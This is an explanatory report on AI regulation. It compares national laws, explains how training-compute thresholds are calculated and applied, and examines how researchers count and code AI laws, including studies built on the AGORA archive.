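South Korea combined industrial policy and regulation in one act. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and those that supply AI for "high-impact" uses such as medical care or hiring have further duties. The safety duties for the most powerful systems begin at 10^26 operations, but the government added other criteria, including whether the system uses the most advanced technology. The maximum fine is much lower than in Europe, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. A large foreign developer might care more about having to appoint a representative in the country whom officials can question.

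Japan's act places almost no binding obligations on companies. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, requires the government to draw up a national AI plan, and calls for companies to cooperate. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies advice, but the act provides no fine for ignoring that advice. A Japanese developer therefore faces less legal risk under this act than an American developer faces under SB 53.

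China's interim measures apply to any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. They do not cover a laboratory that trains even a very large model solely for its own research. If a public service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The labelling rules that regulators issued in March 2025 took effect that September.

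### Four ways to decide who is covered

These laws and Order 14409 use four kinds of scope test: training compute, company revenue, a model's capabilities, and designation by an authority.

A compute threshold is practical because developers can apply it before training starts. They reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, even if training is still under way, and must give its estimate to two significant figures.

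A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford compliance work but doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a model with well over 10^26 operations and still not count as "large" under California or New York law. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

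A capability test comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but someone has to build and run it. Order 14409 relies on a classified test of cyber skills. The EU's legal standard is also based on capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does.

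A provider can contest that presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model lags behind the most advanced ones. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because in the Commission's view such a model still poses the risks that the safeguards are meant to reduce.

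The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as upper-tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that tier. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and the criteria include how many businesses and people use the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. Neither American state has a comparable procedure, so a model's status there depends only on the threshold.

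### Calculating a model's training compute

For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters for every piece of text, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

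Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so its provider must notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's duties. The model triggers no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, however rich the company is, because its training compute is below their threshold of 10^26.

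Now take 2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26

This model exceeds both thresholds. In California, its developer's revenue then determines whether the developer must produce only a short transparency report or meet the full set of duties.

Neither model can be classified under Order 14409 because the agencies keep the threshold secret. Even a published threshold for cyber skills would be hard to apply to a model described only by its size and training data. The smaller model might be better at breaking into computers if its developer had trained it heavily on code.

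One way to get the calculation wrong is to count all of a model's parameters when it uses only some of them for each token, as many recent models do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The right method for this model is to count only the active parameters, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all of them gives about 6 × 10^25, well above it.

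An outsider who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

Neither formula specifies which compute to count. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. So the 400-billion-parameter model could still become a frontier model in California if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, nearly twice as many as the original run used.

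The EU's list is longer. A provider must count the compute it used to generate private training data, including data it threw away, but can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model from which it distilled a smaller one. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that used slightly more than 10^25.

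According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that adapt someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines' usual test is whether the changes took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. California's wording has a similar effect because it counts the compute "the person has used", so a firm that uses little compute to fine-tune another company's very large model probably isn't a frontier developer.

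### Whether compute thresholds catch the right models

One complaint about fixed thresholds is that they will soon catch too many models. When the European Commission explained its choice of 10^25 operations, it estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, by the paper's median forecast.

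The opposite complaint is that dangerous models will fall below the compute thresholds, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of models released between 2012 and 2023, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 a little over two years later. The study's range of five to 14 months per halving implies a wait of about one and a half to four years. DeepSeek-V3's developer, for example, reported results close to those of leading closed models with about a third of the compute that the EU sets as its threshold.

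The first complaint implies that the threshold should rise, and the second that it should fall. The choice depends on which models lawmakers want to cover. If they want only the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has yet explored, the threshold has to rise with the industry. If they want every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it has to fall as training gets cheaper, and it will eventually cover models from universities and small firms. The EU's definition favours the first aim, since "high-impact capabilities" means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change. SB 53 includes both aims. It was meant to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies, but it defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which don't depend on where the frontier is.

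Neither the EU nor the two states count the operations a model uses while answering its users. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that its o1 model solved more mathematics problems the longer it reasoned before answering, so a company could make an uncovered model as capable as a covered one by giving it more time to reason. The operations used to train a parent model also don't count towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it, although the smaller model inherits much of the parent's ability.

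Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds like these to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is a crude measure and proposed using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then base their requirements on what those models can do. The Commission takes a similar position in its guidelines, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable criterion at present.

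The reply is persuasive for the EU, where a second step exists. A provider can argue its way out of the upper tier, and the Commission can bring a smaller model in. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act. The reply works less well for California and New York, where the threshold alone decides which models are covered. Their defence is that covering a harmless model above 10^26 operations only gives its developer some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because its developer then owes the state no framework or incident reports, and officials cannot designate the model.

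California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers. The legislature would have to make any changes.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. Many developers no longer publish parameter counts or the size of their training data, so outsiders have to estimate both, and an error of a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the state's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will name companies, not their models, and it will miss any developer that should have filed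 and didn't. Outsiders can still compare it with their own estimates and ask about developers that seem to be missing.

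## Counts of laws, rules and bills

American state legislators introduced about 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, too many for most people to read individually, so those who want an overall picture usually rely on counts. According to the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual report, the US Congress passed 25 AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, the most of any G20 country, followed by South Korea with 17. American states passed 150 in 2025. Federal bodies issued 58 AI-related "regulations" that year, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President, though Stanford HAI uses the word loosely and includes executive orders.

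### How researchers make a count

Most counts begin with a keyword search. The national figures in the 2026 edition come from Digital Policy Alert, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the procedure. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", an AI system analyses the retrieved texts, and people check the results. The count includes each law once, however many AI provisions it contains, and excludes proposed bills.

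Stanford HAI applies a simpler rule to the American states, counting a law only if its final enacted text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". Anyone can repeat that test, but it selects laws by wording alone. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) profiles a 2024 Massachusetts act that provides $1.26 billion for information technology, of which $25 million, or 2 per cent, is for AI in state government. It also profiles a New York act from the same year that makes social media companies disclose their terms of service. The rule excludes a law on pricing algorithms or facial recognition if the text lacks the phrase. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the filter probably catches only part of state policy.

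Counting each law as one entry causes a different distortion. Congress often folds smaller bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Ten AI provisions passed that way would add one to the count, rather than the ten they would add if passed as separate laws.

Stanford HAI's researchers counted federal regulatory actions by searching the Federal Register for "artificial intelligence", according to the 2025 edition. Trump's September 2026 order to write "super intelligence" instead could cause that search to miss new documents. Some will still contain the old phrase because they cite statutes that use it, but a researcher who doesn't add the new term to the search may mistake the change in wording for a drop in federal activity.

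### When the method changes

The two most recent editions of the AI Index show how much the counting method matters. Both give running totals from 2016, and the later edition covers one more year, so no country's total could fall unless the method changed.

| Country | Laws, 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws, 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
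| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI searched for "artificial intelligence" in the legislation of 116 countries and territories. For the 2026 edition, it switched to Digital Policy Alert's data and covered only the G20, which removed Portugal and Belgium, two of the top four in the earlier ranking. It warns in a footnote that the numbers may differ for this reason. Joining the two series would wrongly suggest that Russia had repealed 15 AI laws and that Japan had more than doubled its output in a year.

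China's count of one law is the most misleading entry in the 2026 edition, because the ranking counts only bills that passed into law and China's rules on generative AI are administrative measures. The ranking also omits the European Union, although the AI Act applies directly in France, Germany and Italy. A count of national statutes is therefore a poor measure of how heavily a country regulates AI companies.

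### One year, several totals

Researchers who counted American state laws for 2025 reached totals from about 20 to almost 160.

At the high end, a centre at New York University counted 159 AI laws and, separately, 37 on data centres, according to its director (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, gives 144 in *2025 State of State AI Policy*. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number at roughly 100. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, had counted 73 by late October.

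The lowest totals come from narrower or earlier counts. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) found 22 measures passed by June 27. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covered only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and left out hundreds that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes or set up task forces. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) listed 11 such bills as signed and nine more as awaiting a governor's decision in the data supplement.

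| Tracker | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | Not given | 159, plus 37 on data centres | End of year |
| Stanford HAI | Not given | 150 | End of year |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | End of year |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | Over 1,000 | About 100 | End of year |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | 73 | Late October |
| Brookings | 260 | 22 | June 27 |
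| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting signature | October |

Brookings had counted 22 AI laws by June 27, and Brennen's centre had counted 121 by July 1. Four days is too short to explain most of that gap, so the two teams must have defined "AI law" differently.

The top three full-year totals are within about 10 per cent of one another, but they may not cover the same laws. MultiState includes autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and budget items that encourage AI investment (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Stanford HAI counts laws on any subject if the phrase appears in them.

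Trackers also differ in when they count a bill as law. Gluck and colleagues used "enacted" for bills that had passed both chambers, even if the governor had not yet signed them. California's governor later vetoed at least two of their nine pending bills, including one on automated decisions in the workplace. MultiState assigns laws to legislative sessions, so its 2025 list includes two Virginia bills signed in 2024.

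Even counts drawn from a single database vary with what is being counted. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of the legislatures, tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025. Gluck and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of them would have put an obligation on industry. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from a professional body for privacy specialists, cites 589 "private sector" bills from the NCSL for the same year, more than half the total. A bill can concern private companies without requiring anything of them, which probably accounts for much of the gap. IAPP's own tracker is narrower still, and leaves out deepfakes and laws for single sectors, according to its article *US state AI legislation*.

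Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 deal with deepfakes. Another 27 contain no mandate, and 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 put specific mandates on private developers or users of AI, mostly in one trade or for one purpose, such as chatbots presented as nurses. Two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set safety duties for frontier developers. Citing all 144 as evidence about frontier AI would therefore overstate the relevant number by a factor of 72.

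### State totals for 2026

Brennen counted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026. By the same date in 2025, there were 121 AI laws and 27 data centre laws, and 39 states had passed at least one AI law. Brennen suggested that federal efforts to block state AI laws may have reduced the number of states acting, though the states that held back showed no simple pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money they stood to lose.

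The legislative calendar may explain part of the fall. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota are exceptions to the usual two-year cycle, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Their legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. These four states passed 31 of the 150 state laws of 2025, based on the difference between the state totals in consecutive editions of the AI Index. Their absence could account for four of the ten missing states and, if Brennen's count has a similar mix, for more than the drop of 12 laws. Legislatures that met in both years may well have passed more laws in 2026 than in 2025.

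The July figure also leaves out the second half of the year, when California usually finishes its legislative work. In 2025, 24 per cent of the year's AI laws in Brennen's count came after July 1. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December notice from a technology trade association, reports that California has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, but it gives no national total. Brennen's centre publishes its full-year summary each December.

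Totals for bills introduced in 2026 also depend on the date of the count and the definitions used. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) took a figure of over 800 from the NCSL's tracker in March. A later article by Engine, which represents start-ups, put the number at more than 1,500 in 45 states (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and*).

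### Passage rates

Most bills fail, and the passage rate measures how many don't:

passage rate = laws enacted ÷ bills introduced

MultiState counted 634 AI-related state bills in 2024, of which 99 (15.6 per cent) were enacted, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 (11.9 per cent) were enacted. The number of laws rose by 45 per cent, but the enactment rate fell because the number of bills almost doubled. Congress passed a far smaller share of its AI-related bills. Stanford HAI counted 221 proposed there in 2024, of which four (1.8 per cent) passed.

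These rates are rough, partly because New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts each pair as two introductions but only one law if it passes. If, for illustration, 100 of the 1,208 bills were duplicates, the true rate for 2025 would be 144 ÷ 1,108, or 13 per cent. Most legislatures also let bills carry over from an odd year to the following even one, so some bills counted as failures in 2025 could still pass in 2026.

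An average passage rate can also hide large differences between bills, because a bill's odds depend on its sponsor, state and content. In the data from Gluck and colleagues, Republicans were the main sponsors of about 25 per cent of the bills introduced but 40 per cent of those enacted, so a Republican's bill was about twice as likely to pass as a Democrat's.

MultiState says that, on average, fewer than 15 per cent of all state bills become law. AI bills therefore pass at a fairly ordinary rate, and the introduction of many bills is weak evidence that many will become law.

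The choice between the two numbers has become part of the dispute over preemption. David Sacks, while he was the White House's lead official on AI, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that companies faced fifty states going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), using an earlier MultiState total, replied that states had enacted only 136 of 1,136 bills in 2025. Companies only have to comply with enacted laws, so the smaller number is a better measure of conflicting duties, and the number of laws with private-sector mandates, 28, is better still. The count alone doesn't settle whether 28 is too many, since a single demanding law in California can shape a company's products everywhere.

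### Counts have no direction

Montana's Right to Compute Act and SB 53 each count as one law. The Montana act requires any government restriction on computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, but it also requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to keep a risk management policy. A tracker that classified laws by whether they tighten or loosen AI regulation would have to list the Montana act under both.

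Laws that loosen earlier laws also raise the total. In 2025, Utah legislators passed an act that limited an existing disclosure duty to high-risk conversations. In 2026, Colorado legislators heavily cut back their 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. A simple count includes both the original Colorado act and the one that cut it back.

Federal totals can also stay almost flat while policy changes. Stanford HAI recorded 59 AI-related regulatory actions in 2024 and 58 in 2025, despite a change of president and a turn towards deregulation. The sources of those actions changed considerably. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most, with 14. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President led with 28, including the order directing agencies to undo actions taken under Biden's Order 14110 and the December order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The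 2025 total still includes a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, published in January, although the Trump administration rescinded it in May.

Researchers can add direction by reading the texts and scoring their content, which costs far more time than a keyword search.

### What counts are good for

Counts are reasonable evidence of attention. By Stanford HAI's count, five witnesses spoke at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 18 did in 2022. The number rose to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public subject, and was 102 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about twenty times the 2017 figure but 22 per cent below the 2023 one, so the reported trend depends on the baseline year. Together, the figures suggest that Congress became interested quickly and has stayed interested at a slightly lower level.

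The witness lists also indicate whom legislators choose to hear. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 per cent. These figures don't show whether company witnesses changed anyone's mind. Frequent discussion of AI in a legislature doesn't reliably lead to laws either. Ireland's parliament had the third-highest number of sessions that mentioned AI from 2016 to 2024, at 659, but the country was not among the top 15 for AI laws.

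Counts of bills are also a reasonable measure of workload. A company's lawyers have to look at a bill to decide whether it is relevant, and legislative staff have to analyse it even if it dies in committee. For this purpose, counts of bills introduced are more useful than counts of laws enacted, and the broad definitions that make other comparisons unreliable cause few problems.

Counts are probably best at showing how widely AI legislation has spread across jurisdictions. By Stanford HAI's counting rule, every state except Missouri and Rhode Island had passed at least one AI-related law by the end of 2025. Checking only whether a state has any such law avoids having to decide how many entries an omnibus act should get, but the result still depends on how an AI law is defined. CAID (2026), a tracker for Colorado, lists 108 AI-related bills, only 38 of which have AI as their main subject.

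Few state measures meet a definition narrow enough for frontier AI. Besides SB 53 and the RAISE Act, they include a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026, which adds yearly outside audits, and a Connecticut provision that protects whistleblowers. Because there are so few, reading them is more informative than counting them.

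## Studies that code the content of legal texts

Researchers use content coding to compare what laws and other official texts require. They ask the same questions of every text and record the answers in a table.

### From a text to a row of data

Researchers start by choosing a corpus, the set of texts they will read. They write a codebook that lists the questions, the permitted answers and the rules for doubtful cases. Coders then read the texts and record their answers. At least two coders should code some of the same texts independently, so that the researchers can measure how often the coders agree.

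The unit of coding affects what the data can show. For example, a researcher who codes individual provisions of SB 53 can record that the duty to report critical safety incidents falls on frontier developers, is mandatory, has a 15-day deadline and, for large developers, carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Coding whole documents is much faster but doesn't show who must do what. The researcher may record only that the act covers dangerous AI capabilities in detail.

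Agreement between coders is easy to overstate when most answers are "no". Suppose two coders each look for a rare risk in 100 documents. Each finds it in six, but only three of those are the same documents. The coders agree on 94 documents out of 100 (three yes, 91 no), which sounds excellent, yet two people who each marked six documents at random would agree on about 89. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for chance:

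kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### What AGORA contains

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains a ready-made corpus called AGORA. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) reported that the archive had over 330 laws, standards and similar documents at its launch. By March 2026 it had more than 1,000.

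According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators read each document in full and decide which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks and harms a text addresses, its governance methods, its incentives for compliance and the fields in which people use the AI. Annotators code only the operative text, so they ignore a preamble about the importance of safety. A second annotator reviews each document, and the project's leaders settle disagreements. Screeners also create a separate record for each AI provision in the annual US defence policy act.

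AGORA's largest omission is general laws that also apply to AI. These are excluded deliberately, because screeners admit only documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is therefore left out, though a federal guidance document on how that act applies to discriminatory AI would be included. The other gaps come from limited resources. The Observatory tries to collect all federal bills, laws and regulations on AI since 2020, along with executive orders, but it gathers state and foreign documents ad hoc, so the absence of a state law from AGORA is no evidence that the state hasn't passed one. The contents also change between versions, so a study needs to name the version it used. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) was version 1.30.0.

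### What 684 federal documents cover

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used AGORA to identify which AI risks and economic sectors US federal documents address. They selected 684 proposed and enacted documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026, so the corpus ends before Order 14409 and the White House accord.

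The scores came from a larger MIT project in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the whole archive. It scored every document on 24 risks and 14 sectors, using three levels:

- 1 (none): the document doesn't mention the risk or sector.
- 2 (minimal): the document mentions it in no more than a few sentences, with little or nothing on specific measures.
- 3 (good): the document explicitly describes measures or obligations, typically in a paragraph or several sentences.

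For risks, the rubric also requires that the document address the risk itself. A bill that creates an oversight board doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it also describes how oversight might fail.

From these scores Hung and colleagues calculated two measures:

breadth = documents that mention the item ÷ all 684 documents

depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the item

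| Risk or sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
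| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | None |
| National security (sector) | 415 | 61% | 282 | 68% |
| Public administration (sector) | 392 | 57% | 269 | 69% |
| Health care (sector) | 170 | 25% | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance (sector) | 93 | 14% | 36 | 39% |

Only the first four risks in the table have a breadth above 30 per cent. No risk reaches a depth of 50 per cent, so federal documents that mention a risk usually cover it in a few sentences. Most of the social and environmental risks, such as job losses and the energy use of data centres, have low breadth and depth. Among the sectors, only national security and public administration have a depth above 50 per cent. The federal government writes in most detail about its own use of AI.

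Over six years, 40 federal documents described measures against dangerous capabilities in at least some detail, and ten did so for AI that pursues its own goals. These two rows are the most informative for someone tracking frontier AI.

These figures are evidence of what federal officials and legislators pay attention to, which Hung and colleagues call "documentary attention". They are poor evidence of what the law requires, because the corpus mixes bills with enacted texts and counts a bill that died in committee the same as an executive order in force. Congress enacts so few of its AI bills that a table based only on enacted texts could look quite different. AGORA records whether each document is proposed, enacted or defunct, so a researcher could produce that table without recoding the documents.

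The rows for two other risks need checking before anyone cites them. The paper's appendix swaps the description of fraud and scams with that of cyberattacks and weapons. This may be only a printing error, but if the language model used the swapped descriptions, the 160 documents listed under fraud are about cyberattacks and weapons, and the 112 listed under weapons are about fraud.

### Comparing coverage with experts' ratings

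Hung and colleagues then compared the coverage with the views of 272 experts, who in late 2025 rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The ratings came from a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds.

The first comparison uses only how often documents mention a sector. For one sector and one risk:

normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

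sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk

attention divergence = normalised vulnerability − sector share

Suppose the experts rate a sector's vulnerability at 4, and 30 per cent of the documents on the risk mention the sector. The normalised vulnerability is (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the attention divergence is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

The second comparison also takes account of depth, here the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that give good coverage. If no document gave good coverage, multiplying by depth would reduce the total to zero, even for a sector that many documents mention. Hung and colleagues prevented this by setting a floor of 0.1:

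adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth

coverage = √(sector share × adjusted depth)

integrated governance divergence = normalised vulnerability − coverage

A depth of 0.25 gives an adjusted depth of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. Coverage is √(0.30 × 0.325) ≈ 0.31, and the integrated divergence is about 0.44.

That is slightly lower than the first score, even though three-quarters of the documents cover the sector in little depth. The square root of a product always lies between the two numbers, so including depth reduces the divergence whenever adjusted depth is higher than sector share. Comparing two sectors on the same score makes sense, but a small difference between one sector's two scores may come from the formula alone.

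To get one figure per sector, Hung and colleagues squared the 24 divergences, averaged the squares and took the square root. This method gives large divergences extra weight. Divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 on two risks would give a result of 0.4, while 0.1 and 0.7, which have the same average, would give 0.5. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector's score can rise because documents mention it more than its rating would suggest.

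Finance and insurance had the largest attention divergence of any sector. The median expert rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. For fraud, the median rating was 5, but only 20 per cent of the relevant documents mentioned the sector, a divergence of 0.80. When depth was included, finance and health care had the two highest scores.

The formula subtracts a share of documents from an opinion about vulnerability, and there is no reason the two should be equal. For a sector rated 5, the divergence would be zero only if every document on the risk mentioned that sector, including documents about schools or the army. The score for fraud in finance therefore doesn't show that the government has done only a fifth of what it should. Hung and colleagues note that most divergences are positive by construction, and they treat the scores as a relative ranking.

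The ranking is fairly stable when the formula changes. Lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.05 made health care and national security swap places, and leaving out AI welfare, which no document mentions, moved only a few sectors. The main reason to doubt the result on finance, which neither check addresses, is that AGORA excludes general laws. A bank that uses AI to reject loan applicants has to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, but the corpus doesn't include it. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated parts of the American economy, so a low score may show only that their regulators didn't need new texts about AI. The ranking is best used to decide which sectors to examine next.

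Content scores also leave out legal force. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that uses a different scale, scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at 2.3 for alignment and control and the EU AI Act at 1.3. A table of only these scores would rank the voluntary policy higher, even though Anthropic can rewrite it and the AI Act is backed by fines.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

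*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records legal force separately. It covers the EU and 19 countries or territories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. According to outside estimates, no developer in these jurisdictions had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by July 30, 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere came closest to the threshold.

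The researchers looked for four kinds of provision on general-purpose AI: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models or check claims about them, prohibitions together with ways of detecting violations, and duties to report serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 legal texts and policy documents. For each provision, they recorded the legal status of the text, the strength of the wording, who had to act and what would happen if they didn't.

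They also recorded absences. In most databases, an empty cell can mean that a country has no such rule or that nobody looked. In this study, they could enter "confirmed absent" only after searching the official sources with a fixed set of terms and having an outside expert review the country report. Otherwise, they had to enter "coverage uncertain". South Africa's entries were empty in all four areas, and because of this procedure, that is evidence that the country had no such rules.

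The total of 205 confirmed absences is harder to interpret. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so many of the absences must refer to individual documents. The figure for incident reporting is clearer. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although two of the ten, France and Germany, have one under EU law.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The total number of provisions is a poor guide to a country's binding law on AI models. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding. All 12 are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. South Korea has only 16 provisions, eight of them binding, but its AI Basic Act places duties on developers.

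The gap between activity and obligation is widest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 jurisdictions. Ninety allow or require an organisation to assess itself, and most specify a type of test but not what counts as passing. Six of the 136 are in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

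In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues state that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But in their detailed findings, they list Article 30 of South Korea's act as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. The discrepancy may arise because the act's duties fall on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that only use AI. A tracker should list South Korea as a possible exception and link to Article 30.

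Incident reporting is the least developed area. Of 27 provisions, 19 give no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are EU law and the other applies to Brazilian courts. Prohibitions are more common, but 56 per cent of the 127 identified don't specify how anyone would detect a violation.

The 22 per cent figure measures legal form, which can differ from practice. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a supplier that ignores the government's purchasing guideline may lose the sale. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that disregards the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. Some of the other 78 per cent therefore has practical force, but legal texts alone can't show how much.

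The EU also scored high because Schwab and colleagues based their definitions and categories partly on the AI Act, which made the Act likely to fit them well. They acknowledge this.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that people in AI governance expect too much of countries without frontier developers. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers would be politically fragile, and that international agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht concludes that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders.

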